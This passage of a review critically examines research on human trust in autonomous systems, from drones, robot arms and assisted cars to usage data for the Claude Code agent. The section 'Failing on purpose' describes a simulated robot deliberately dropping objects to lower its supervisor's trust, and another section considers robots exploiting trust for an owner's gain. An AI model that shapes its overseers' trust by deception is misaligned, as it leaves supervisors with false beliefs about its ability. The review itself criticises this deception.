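| Participant's own preference | Drone seems cautious (42) | Drone seems daring (66) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer location | 75% | 66% |
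| Riskier location | 60% | 72% |

At a given level of capability, people who saw the drone as more daring tended to report slightly more trust in it, but those who preferred the safer location were less likely to delegate to it. A general trust rating misses this pattern, and it also doesn't show whether trust comes from an ability that the next task needs. Someone who trusts the drone because it copes with storms has learned little about whether it can put out a fire.

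Xie and colleagues compared several models of delegation using the Akaike information criterion, a score based on how closely a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and researchers usually treat a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence for the lower-scoring model. A model with only the trust rating scored 82 points worse than the full model. Removing intention from the full model worsened its score by 84 points, and removing capability worsened it by 39.

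These differences are large, but they come from the data used to fit the models, and the penalty for extra parameters is only a substitute for testing the models on new people. None of the models used the drone's actual successes and failures, so the comparison covers different sets of beliefs but no performance-only model like Guo and Yang's.

The simpler models also seem to have lacked more than intention. The paper reports a second score that penalizes extra terms more heavily, and the gap between the two scores implies that the model "without intention" had three fewer terms than the full one. The missing terms were probably inferred intention, the participant's own preference, and the combination of the two. Some of the improvement may therefore come from including the participant's preference about where to go. A fairer comparison would have used a model that combined that preference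 with the trust rating.

"Intention" in this experiment means a preference for risk. The results support including a machine's aims in a model of trust, but they provide no evidence about goodwill, since a drone's preference for risk doesn't imply ill will toward its supervisor.

The same software controlled the pilot for both groups of 200 people, but one group thought another person was flying. That group reported more trust, by about 0.28 standard deviations, and thought the pilot's aims were closer to their own. They did not delegate significantly more often, with a difference of only about 0.10 standard deviations. The belief about who was flying therefore affected people's reported views more clearly than how often they delegated.

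### Feeling understood by a robot

Mutual understanding is harder to study in this way because it develops as the person and the system work together. For *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) had 20 people guide a simulated wheeled robot through a disaster site to find a victim and return. They could drive it with a joypad or click on a destination and let it drive itself. For ten participants, only they could switch between the two modes. The other ten had *mixed-initiative* control, in which the robot's software could also switch.

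Each operator did five identical runs. During each run, a second task took up the operator's attention for 30 seconds, and at a different point, noise disrupted the robot's laser scanner for 30 seconds. After each run, operators rated their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Two of the statements, "I accurately perceived the robot's intentions" and "The robot accurately perceived my intentions", measured shared understanding.

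In the mixed-initiative group, operators who reported more shared understanding switched modes less often (a rank correlation of −0.66) and finished sooner (−0.72). Trust in the robot did not correlate significantly with either, but a correlation would have been hard to detect because the group's trust ratings averaged 4.71 out of 5 and hardly varied. Understanding a robot may matter more than trusting it, but this lack of variation could also explain the difference.

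Ten people are too few to estimate the size of either relationship precisely. A rough 95% interval for the correlation with switching is −0.05 to −0.91. The researchers compared three kinds of rating with six measures of work in two groups, which allows 36 correlations. About two of these would be significant by chance alone, and the paper reports three significant correlations. In the group where only the operator could switch, shared understanding did not correlate significantly with anything.

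A larger sample would narrow these intervals but wouldn't show what caused what. Operators who understood the robot may have worked faster and seen less need to switch. But operators rated their understanding after each run, so those who had just finished quickly may have concluded that they and the robot understood each other. Skilled drivers may also have needed fewer switches and felt more in tune with the robot. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that correlation doesn't establish causation. Researchers could settle the direction by explaining the robot's switching rule to a random half of the operators and comparing the two halves.

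The software decided when to switch by comparing the robot's speed with the speed an ideal route planner would have chosen, without estimating what the operator was thinking. A high rating on the statement about the robot's perception therefore shows that the robot switched at moments that suited the operator, which is useful, but the robot could do that without understanding the operator's intentions.

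### Trust and results in aircraft crews

If trust helps teams, better teams should report more of it. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* with 22 crews operating a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. In each crew, two participants served as navigator and photographer and exchanged text messages with a pilot they believed was a computer program. The pilot was a trained experimenter using a restricted vocabulary. This "Wizard of Oz" method lets researchers study a teammate more capable than any program they could build, though people may respond differently to a real program's mistakes.

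The crews flew ten missions over two long sessions, photographing targets while the researchers introduced faults. After each session, participants answered 25 questions about trust. The researchers left out two crews with contradictory results and used an algorithm to sort the other 20 into low-, medium- and high-performing groups.

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall trust (p = 0.715). They differed on six individual questions, five about the other human and one about whether participants would tell the pilot about their own mistakes. On that last question, low-performing crews averaged 3.31 on a five-point scale, medium-performing crews 4.35 and high-performing crews 3.79. Only the difference between the low and medium groups was significant, yet the paper concludes from this one question that low-performing crews trusted the pilot less than both other groups did.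 The paper also describes its scale inconsistently, with 1 meaning "strongly agree" in one place and "strongly disagree" in another.

The 2021 journal version, *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, concludes that trust is important for team performance. The experiment can't show this, because the researchers did not assign crews to different levels of trust or performance. The 2019 paper leaves open whether low trust makes crews perform badly or whether crews that were going to perform badly also come to trust less.

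Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second. In the ten minutes before the second questionnaire, the researchers staged a cyber-attack in which the pilot flew toward enemy territory while denying it. Only 41% of crews dealt with this successfully. Participants may have lost trust because the pilot flew badly or because it lied to them. Showing half of the crews the same wrong turn without the denial could have separated these two explanations.

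### Changing what people know about the machine

Some recent experiments change what people know about a machine, or how much control they have over it, without changing its performance. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025), people rated their trust in a coaching robot that varied in how openly it shared information, whether the user had control, and whether it acted on its own initiative.

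| Transparency | User control | Proactivity | Average trust | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Yes | 4.81 | 1.31 |
| Low | Yes | No | 4.46 | 1.35 |
| High | No | No | 4.10 | 1.24 |
| Low | No | Yes | 3.96 | 1.34 |

When the conditions are averaged in pairs, user control raised trust by about 0.46 standard deviations, a moderate effect, while transparency (0.19) and proactivity (0.08) had small effects. However, the experiment used only four of the eight possible combinations of these features. Transparency and proactivity were either both high or both low in the two conditions with user control, and they differed in the two without it, so the apparent effect of control could come partly from how the other two features combine.

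People also tended to trust the robot more in conditions where they thought it handled their privacy more appropriately. This resembles the worry about the drone's reef images, since a robot coach can give excellent advice and still pass on what it hears. A performance-based model would predict the same trust in all four conditions. But the effects are on trust ratings, not on how much people use the robot.

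*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) found no such effect when researchers varied the transparency and sociability of a healthcare robot that contradicted a person's memory. None of the five trust scores (reliability, competence, ethics, transparency and benevolence) differed significantly between the four conditions. The test statistics ranged from 0.31 to 2.32, below the average of about 3 expected when conditions make no difference. People in the more transparent conditions did not rate the robot as significantly more transparent, so the change may have been too subtle to notice. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about what a noticeable change would do.

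How much a machine's aims affect trust may depend on the level of risk. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports simulations in which a robot whose priorities matched the person's earned more trust only when the risk was high. At low risk, even a robot with mismatched priorities could earn high trust. In an accompanying experiment with people, matching priorities improved trust and workload under high risk. However, a robot with different priorities may also make different choices, so these results don't isolate the effect of knowing its aims.

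The same difficulty affects an experiment on mutual understanding in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). Researchers gave a robot either a correct or an incorrect model of its partner's attitude to risk. With the incorrect model, teams earned lower rewards and completed fewer tasks, both in simulation and with real people. Because the researchers chose which model the robot used, the experiment provides better causal evidence than a correlation between ratings and results. It shows that a machine's model of its partner can affect team performance. But a performance record would also include the lower scores, so the experiment doesn't show that adding mutual understanding to a trust model would improve its predictions.

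A study of software agents comes closer to doing this. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), people played a game in which two players' interests partly conflict. After a round, they chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. Their impressions of the agent's warmth and competence predicted this choice better than objective performance did. Warmth is close to perceived goodwill, and the choice is an action with consequences. But people may have rated the agent as warmer because they enjoyed the round. The game also gave the agent opportunities to be selfish, which a coastline tracker doesn't have.

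### When the goal is fixed and known

Defenders of performance-based models can reply that most supervised machines do one job whose goal everyone knows, and that reliability then explains most of the variation in trust. They often cite Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011). *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* combined results from studies published between 1996 and 2010. Some of these studies reported correlations with trust, and others reported differences between groups, which the table gives in standard deviations.

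| Type of factor | Average correlation | Studies | Average group difference | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 | 5 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.03 | 5 | 0.47 | 8 |
| Environment | 0.11 | 4 | 0.47 | 5 |
| Person | 0.09 | 7 | −0.02 | 2 |

Performance, which includes reliability and false alarms, had the strongest relationship with trust in both the correlational and experimental results. Attributes such as personality and human likeness had almost no correlation with trust, although they had a moderate effect in experiments.

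These figures don't show that performance explains most of the variation in trust, though. A correlation of 0.34 corresponds to about 12% of the variation, and a group difference of 0.71 corresponds to about 11% if the groups are equal in size. The correlations varied widely between studies, and sampling error accounted for only about 3% of those differences. Performance may explain much more when goals are fixed and machines differ greatly in reliability, but Hancock and colleagues did not analyse such cases separately.

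They did not include intentions among the categories they compared, and they list shared mental models among the topics with too little research. Performance therefore ranks first only among the factors researchers had tested by 2010. Almost all the studies measured trust with a single set of ratings after an interaction, so the ranking may not apply to takeovers. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, a later update, identifies several more factors that significantly influence trust and still groups factors by person, robot and context.

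Trust between people seems to work somewhat differently. *How and why humans trust* (2023), a meta-analysis of 338 studies, found that a person's reputation and how close the two people were best predicted trustworthiness in experiments. A drone can have a reputation, but it is harder to see what closeness to it would mean, so this is weak evidence that relationships matter as much with machines.

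The reply is right that if every drone in a fleet has the same goal and every supervisor knows it, beliefs about that goal don't vary and so can't predict who will take over. Xie and colleagues found an effect of intention partly because they gave their drones different attitudes to risk. But supervisors may not know a drone's goal even when it is fixed. A supervisor might suspect, for example, that the drone is collecting reef images for someone else. Researchers could test whether such suspicions lead to takeovers by giving two groups the same drone and flights, telling only one group that the images go to another customer, and comparing how often each group takes over.

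## Do teams work better when the machine estimates trust?

A rough estimate of trust could be useful even if it often fails to predict a particular takeover. For example, the coastline drone's software could estimate its supervisor's trust and use the estimate to decide when to slow down, ask for help or attempt a difficult stretch. If the team then did better than with a drone that only tried to follow the shore well, that would be a practical reason to model trust. Researchers have tested this idea by having people work with the same robot under control programs that either account for trust or ignore it.

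### Bottles before the wine glass

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a robot arm and a person clear three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the arm reached for an object, the person could let it continue, or stop it and move the object themselves. The team scored points for each object:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
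|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes the object | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arm could handle all five objects, but people new to it often stopped it from taking the glass. Chen and colleagues wanted it to plan around this reluctance. They used a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard method for planning a series of actions when something important is hidden. Here the hidden quantity is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each step of the trust-POMDP goes like this:

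1. The robot reaches for an object.
2. The person lets it continue or intervenes, depending on their trust and on what the team could win or lose.
3. The team receives its points, and the person's trust changes with the outcome.
4. The software updates its probabilities for the seven levels of trust.

The robot chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. An action with little immediate reward can therefore be worthwhile if it reveals the person's trust or changes it in a useful way.

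The researchers learned the rules for steps 2 and 3 from 222 people who did the task online. In their model, the probability that a person lets the robot continue is

S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

where S is the same S-shaped curve as in OPTIMo and b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, which depends on trust. With two invented values of b, the formula gives these probabilities:

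| Belief in success | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 80% | 86% |

More trust makes little difference to the expected reward from a bottle but greatly increases the expected reward from the glass. If the robot never drops anything, the expected reward from the glass is 0.14 points when b is 0.5 and 2.57 when b is 0.9. It makes sense for the robot to take the bottles first, because people are more likely to allow this when their trust is low, and each success raises their trust before the robot reaches for the glass.

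Chen and colleagues compared this plan with a "myopic" one that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first. They tested both on 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with a real robot arm. The robot always succeeded.

| Trust-POMDP compared with myopic plan | Online | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |
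| Gain in team reward, in standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Both gains in reward were statistically significant, but each in-person group had only ten people, so a rough 95% interval for the larger gain runs from 0.5 to 2.5.

People's trust ratings followed a similar path under both plans. The trust-POMDP did better because it left the glass until people had seen the robot succeed with other objects, not because it made them more trusting overall. This suggests that a robot could do just as well with a fixed rule to take the bottles first, without estimating anyone's trust during the task, but Chen and colleagues didn't test such a rule. Their experiments show that it helps to consider trust when planning the order, but they don't establish that tracking each person's trust from moment to moment helps.

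The results also do not show that a hidden trust state predicts interventions better than the robot's record does. The researchers compared their trust model of people's choices with one in which belief in the robot never changed. The trust model fitted slightly better (a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40), but it has at least three more parameters, and the Akaike criterion's penalty for these would cancel out the improvement. A better comparison would be with a model in which belief changes directly with the robot's successes and failures.

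### Failing on purpose

Trust can also be too high. In further simulations, Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass. If people let it try, the team would lose 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8), but if they intervened, it would lose none. The robot's best plan was to reach for the glass first, because people were most likely to intervene at the start.

The researchers then allowed the robot to fail on purpose, and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points. The new plan began with the can, to test the simulated person's trust. If the person intervened, the software inferred that trust was already low and there was no need to reduce it. If the person let the robot take the can, the software inferred that trust was high. The robot then deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would be more likely to stop it from taking the glass.

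The lower reward for bottles helps explain this behaviour. Failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, so it raises the expected score if it makes the person more than about 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass (0.9 ÷ 7.8). At the original reward of one point per bottle, the increase would have to be about 38 percentage points.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.33 points, compared with −1.67 for a plan that tried to keep trust as high as possible. The difference is small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but it shows that maximising trust can reduce the team's score. No people took part, so we don't know how real people would react to a robot that suddenly began dropping bottles.

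The simulated robot also could not leave the glass to the person, even though it was likely to get that job wrong. Failing on purpose looks useful only because the robot lacked this option. If it could leave the glass and handled the other objects safely, it would score at least zero, and up to 2.9 points if the person let it take all four, which is better than −1.33 in either case.

### Asking for help

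In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) simulated a wheeled robot with an arm that collected objects from grocery shelves while a supervisor watched through its cameras. For each object, the robot could try to collect it by itself or ask the supervisor to collect it with a joystick. The supervisor could also interrupt an attempt. The human-robot team scored 3 points if the robot succeeded, 1 if it asked for help, −4 if it failed and 0 if the supervisor interrupted.

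The robot succeeded on 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, which had an obstacle in the way. Mangalindan and colleagues used data from 33 people to fit a model in which trust is either high or low and can't be observed directly. In the fitted model, supervisors would let the robot try hard objects 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low. They nearly always let it try easy ones.

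Under the resulting plan, the robot asked for help only with hard objects, and only when the estimated probability of high trust was no more than about 0.73. Mangalindan and colleagues describe these requests partly as a way to build trust, but the next reward alone nearly explains the plan, and planning further ahead hardly changed the robot's decision. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, and a request is worth 1, so the robot should try if there is more than an 80% chance that the supervisor will let it. The chance is 80% when the probability of high trust is (0.80 − 0.43) ÷ (0.94 − 0.43), or about 0.73.

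Eighteen new participants worked with both this robot and one that ignored trust, in random order. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). Average trust on Schaefer's 14-item questionnaire was 44 before the experiment. It was higher after participants worked with the trust-aware robot (50.7) than after they worked with the other (44.9; p = 0.03).

The comparison robot never asked for help because its designers had calculated that attempting a hard object was worth 1.02 points on average, allowing for interruptions, while asking for help was worth 1. If supervisors had interrupted slightly more often in the earlier data, the same calculation would have produced a robot that always asked for help with hard objects. That robot would have been a stricter comparison, because it would show whether the benefit came from estimating trust or just from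 asking for help.

A rough calculation suggests that the advantage over such a rival would be modest. Each participant saw 20 easy and 20 hard objects with each robot. At the published success rates, a robot that always asked for help with the hard objects would average about 76 points. One that attempted every object and was never interrupted would average about 81, the highest average that any mix of asking and attempting could reach. If the success rates stayed the same in the second experiment, estimating trust could add at most about five points, and the trust-aware robot's median of 84 was probably partly due to luck.

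The scoring also favours requests. The supervisor collects the object with the joystick after either a request or an interruption, but the team gets a point only after a request. This is reasonable if requests spare the supervisor from watching for trouble. But if requests earned nothing, the robot would have no immediate incentive to ask.

*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) extended the work to supervisors who also had to keep a cursor on a moving ball. The new plan depended on how well the supervisor was tracking the ball as well as how much they trusted the robot. If the supervisor was tracking poorly, the robot asked for help with every hard object, then waited so the supervisor could finish tracking before helping.

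Only five people tested the plan, after eleven had provided data for the model. The median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked for help, and interruptions fell from 23 to 16. Part of that drop is automatic, because nobody can interrupt a robot that has already stopped to ask for help. The paper reports no test of statistical significance.

Both papers suggest that asking for help can raise trust, but the evidence is weak. In the 33-person model, a request for help with a hard object had a 0.13 probability of changing low trust to high trust, with a stated uncertainty of 0.17. In the later model, trust after such a request is 0.92 times the previous level plus 0.52, so a supervisor's trust would rise from 5 to 5.12 but fall from 8 to 7.88. Trust therefore moves toward 6.5, and the average rating after these requests was already above that, at 6.98.

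### Slowing down when trust falls

In Xu's approach, the robot changes how it moves instead of choosing what to attempt. When OPTIMo estimates that the supervisor's trust has dropped noticeably, the robot slows down and steers more smoothly. Xu calls this *Trust-Aware Conservative Control*. It should give the robot and the supervisor more time to react, and make the robot look hesitant, which may prompt the supervisor to help.

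The trigger depends on recent changes in estimated trust. The software subtracts the highest estimate of the previous 15 seconds from the latest one if trust is falling, or the lowest if trust is rising. The robot becomes cautious when a fall passes one threshold and returns to normal when a rise passes another. Xu sets both thresholds for each supervisor based on how their estimated trust changed around interventions in earlier sessions.

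With an invented threshold of −0.03 and the weights of the participant described earlier, software failures alone would take 12 seconds to trigger a slowdown of the drone. An intervention or a report of lost trust could trigger it sooner, but the supervisor would have noticed the problem by then.

Xu tested three versions on 46 people who supervised a simulated drone:

| Version | Speed when cautious | Time constant for smoothing the steering |
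|---|---|---|
| Strongly cautious | 60% of normal | 1 second |
| Mildly cautious | 80% of normal | 0.5 seconds |
| Baseline | Never becomes cautious | None |

A longer time constant makes the drone respond more slowly to each new steering command. All three versions could also learn from the supervisor's corrections. Xu predicted that the mild version would rank best on both objective measures (performance and workload) and subjective ones (trust and how hard the robot seemed to be trying to collaborate). Field trials with 12 people then extended the comparison to a self-driving car.

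Xu claims "diverse efficiency gains" for trust-seeking robots in controlled experiments and in the field. That claim covers a whole framework, including the ability to learn from corrections, which the baseline here shares, so it does not establish that reacting to lost trust helped. Even if the mild version clearly outperformed the baseline, a drone that sometimes flies slowly and smoothly may simply be easier to supervise, whatever makes it slow down. The strong version helps test whether more caution is always better, but not whether trust is the right trigger. To test that, Xu would need a drone that became cautious equally often in response to its own software failures, with no estimate of trust.

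The design also does little to help a supervisor who trusts the drone too much. If the supervisor missed a mistake like the one over the Barbados reef, which the software couldn't detect either, the drone would head out to sea at full speed.

### Influencing trust and deserving it

A machine that can estimate and change trust could also exploit it. The trust-POMDP would also work for a robot whose owner earned money whenever people didn't intervene and paid nothing for broken glasses. If the robot's reward for dropping a glass were 0 instead of −9, its rewards would favor building trust with the bottles before attempting a glass it was likely to drop. The person would see the same early successes as with a capable robot and would trust it more, even though it had become no more trustworthy.

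The usual reply is that designers should aim for calibrated trust, not high trust. Chen and colleagues' simulated robot lowered trust when it was likely to fail, because their reward function penalized breaking the glass. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes keeping trust "good enough" for the current task. A robot team could do this by building or repairing trust, or by lowering it when the robots' abilities no longer suit the task. It could also give people more control, so that the task requires less trust. Webb and Hunt want people to make the morally difficult decisions, such as whether a robot should keep watching a building or help evacuate a civilian.

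Calibrating trust means not raising it when the robot is bad, but this requires knowing how good the robot is. Chen and colleagues set the 90% failure rate themselves, so they knew it. The Barbados drone's software would have overestimated its own ability over the reef, and a program that adjusted the supervisor's trust to match that estimate would have made the supervisor less careful when careful supervision mattered most.

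A person can also reach the right level of trust for the wrong reasons. Someone who has seen the robot deliberately drop three bottles may rightly refuse to let it take the glass, but also mistakenly conclude that it can't handle bottles. They may then carry every bottle at the next table themselves. In Lee and See's terms, their trust has poor specificity, because the robot lowered their trust in everything it does to correct their trust in one thing.

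Some designs inform the supervisor, while others only shape what the supervisor does. One way to tell them apart is to consider what would happen if the supervisor knew the rule the robot was following.

| Design | What the supervisor can learn from it | If the supervisor knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining where the robot tends to fail | The limits of its ability | It still works |
| Taking the bottles first | That the robot can handle bottles, but little about the glass | It may still work, though easy successes may count for less |
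| Asking for help when estimated trust is low | That the robot expects an interruption | It still avoids the interruption but no longer looks like caution |
| Slowing down when estimated trust falls | That the software has detected their doubts | It still gives them more time to react |
| Failing on purpose | Something false about the robot's ability | It stops working |

Mangalindan and colleagues' robot has the same 75% chance of success on every hard object, and it uses its estimate of the supervisor's trust to decide when to ask for help with one. They suggest that people trust a robot more after a request because it seems to be avoiding a likely failure. But a supervisor who took the request as a sign that this hard object was harder than the others would be mistaken. The robot could avoid this misunderstanding by giving its chance of success along with the request.

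Webb and Hunt's proposals include both kinds of design. Their *trust priming* is mostly training before a mission in how the robots make decisions and where they may fail, which informs people. But they define the term more broadly, as shaping people's mental models to make good outcomes more likely, and they cite an experiment in which what people were told about a chatbot changed how trustworthy and empathetic it seemed. They also expect people to have more confidence in a robot when they understand its decisions. Honest training should instead lower people's confidence in a robot that performs poorly.

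Chen and colleagues give a reason not to rely on information alone. They suggest that drivers may ignore Tesla's warnings about its Autopilot system after it has driven well for thousands of miles, because a warning can't easily undo the trust built by that experience. This may well be true, but it doesn't justify deception, because a robot can act on its limits openly by stopping in front of the glass and leaving the glass to the person.

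Deception can also damage trust in a way that the trust-POMDP leaves out. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them, and that trust therefore depends mainly on how capable it seems. A person who discovered that the robot had dropped the bottles on purpose might think better of its ability and worse of its intentions. The model has only one number for trust, which changes with the robot's performance, so it could not represent both reactions.

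## What usage records of cars and software agents can show

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few hours and took place in a laboratory or online. People use driver-assistance systems and coding agents for months, on real roads and projects, and the companies that make them can record nearly every control input. The companies have far fewer ratings of trust to compare with these records, so everyday products are a good test of how much researchers can learn about trust from logs alone.

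### Six weeks with a partly automated car

A car with Level 2 automation steers itself and controls its own speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, followed 30 people who had never used such a system. Each borrowed a Tesla, Volvo, Nissan or Cadillac for six to eight weeks and commuted in it on an interstate highway. Cameras recorded the road, the driver and the icons that showed whether the automation was on. One day a week the drivers had to leave the automation off, so the researchers could compare each person's commutes with and without it.

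The drivers also answered questions about trust and other attitudes from time to time. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023) brings the recordings and the answers together:

| Measure | Change over six to eight weeks |
|---|---|
| Share of time with the automation on | Fairly steady, above 70% |
| Warnings from the car | More frequent |
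| Secondary tasks, such as texting | More frequent, with or without automation |
| Reported willingness to give up control and monitor less closely | Higher |

The warnings suggest a change that a log of how long the automation was on would not show, because these cars often issue warnings when drivers look away from the road or put too little force on the steering wheel. The steady usage is also weak evidence of steady trust. The researchers had told the drivers to use the automation as often as they felt comfortable, and paid them about $300 each, so some of the use may have been cooperation. The drivers did use their judgement, though, and switched to manual control more in demanding conditions.

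The extra warnings could mean that the drivers had come to trust the steering, or that they had learned how the warnings worked. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 new users of Tesla's Autopilot responded faster to the car's attention reminders as a month went on, but also looked away from the road more and did more things other than drive. A driver who knows that a quick nudge of the wheel will clear a reminder can use the reminders as a cue for when to touch it. Such a driver can predict the reminders but doesn't necessarily trust the car to stay in its lane.

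Drivers also differ in how their behavior changes. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of 10, 10 and 9 people over four weeks. In two groups, distraction and hands-free driving became more likely in the last two weeks. In the third, both were common from the start, so measuring only change would have missed that group's inattention.

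The result hardest to reconcile with trust-based models comes from the AAA survey, in which drivers' trust did not appear to influence how they judged the automation, how much attention they reported paying, or whether they intended to use or buy it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety calls this unexpected. But the study had 30 people, so it could easily have missed an effect of the usual size. With that sample, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, more than twice the average of 0.15 that Patton found between trust and reliance.

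Other evidence points the other way. A UK government review of research on driver assistance found that familiarity generally raised trust, and that drivers who overestimated a system monitored it less. In *Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, a survey of experienced users, people with more trust reported doing more secondary tasks. However, people reported their trust and their secondary tasks in the same questionnaire, so the link could come from some people liking to present themselves as relaxed about their cars, even if they drive no differently.

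Respondents to that survey also explained why they turned the automation off. Their main reasons were that they didn't trust it and that driving is sometimes fun, but a log would record the same button press for both.

### Drivers who explained their takeovers

Asking drivers about each takeover soon after it happens can separate their reasons for taking over. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), 17 people commuted with a system that controlled the car's speed. The system recorded their takeovers, and the drivers noted the reason for each one. They also filled in a questionnaire.

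Drivers most often took over because the car's behaviour did not match their preferences, even though the car was operating in conditions it could handle. They also took over because the car was about to leave those conditions or had misread something. Drivers who took over more often were less satisfied with the system, especially when they took over in conditions it could handle.

A driver can trust a car without being satisfied with it. The driver may be certain that it will brake in time for a bend and still find it annoyingly slow. If most takeovers are such adjustments, a high intervention rate is better evidence that the car is badly tuned than that the driver distrusts it. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, since a driver who already dislikes the system may be quicker to correct it.

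Software can do some of this sorting without asking anyone. According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), neural networks have distinguished voluntary takeovers from those the system's design required. Researchers could then exclude the required takeovers from a count meant to measure trust, much as OPTIMo discounts an intervention when the target changes. The classification would not show whether a voluntary takeover came from distrust, preference or boredom.

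A takeover can even help preserve trust. Some Tesla users in *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) kept trusting the system after its braking had made them feel unsafe, partly because they could take over so easily. The paper suggests that being able to take control lowered the risk they perceived. If so, a driver who intervenes often and easily might trust the system more than one who has never had to intervene.

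### Coding agents: more freedom and more interruptions

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to edit files, run commands and test the results. Its user can approve each action or let the agent proceed and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's own agent, and measured interruptions per turn. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

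| | Newer users | Experienced users | Usual reading of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) | More trust |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% | Less trust |

The two measures come from the same product but seem to conflict, which Anthropic explains as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway. Experienced users let it run and step in when it goes wrong. The drone's supervisor might similarly stop approving every turn at a river mouth but steer more often over reefs.

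A calculation with invented rates shows how large this effect could be. Suppose all users, new or experienced, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when the agent runs freely. If 20% of turns run freely, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. If 40% do, it is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%. The overall rate would nearly double even though nobody had become more likely to interrupt in either mode.

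This treats shares of sessions as shares of turns, and a gap of 20 percentage points between the modes is large. The change of mode therefore probably explains only part of the increase. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also have better instincts about when to step in, or may attempt harder tasks. Publishing the interruption rate separately for each mode would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, the overall rate is a poor measure of trust, because handing over more control can itself raise the rate.

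The figures may also compare different kinds of people at different levels of experience. The data on automatic approval cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number, so the average rate of automatic approval could rise with experience even if no individual's trust did. Following the same users over time would avoid this problem.

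Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that the default settings require approval of every action, so some of the rise may come from people changing those settings to give the agent more independence as they learn what it can do. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the interruption data under a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase from 5% to 9% of turns is close to a doubling, but 91% of turns are still uninterrupted, so it is defensible to describe the change as either large or small.

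Anthropic also had its model, Claude, sort 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 19% involved no obvious complaint. Those users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Claude inferred these reasons from the transcripts, and nobody asked the users why they had interrupted.

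From August to December, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fits a performance-based model well, since a better agent needs less correction. The decline doesn't contradict the interruption data, because it covers the whole staff while the agent was improving rapidly, not individual users as they gained experience.

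The agent's own behaviour also affects the count. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Each question lets the user correct the agent without interrupting it, as when Mangalindan and colleagues' robot asked for help before anyone could stop it. An update that made the agent ask more questions could therefore lower the intervention rate while users' trust stayed the same.

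Task difficulty can also make usage records a misleading measure of trust. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to have some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, which is more likely than people trusting agents most with the hardest work.

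### What a 97% approval rate means

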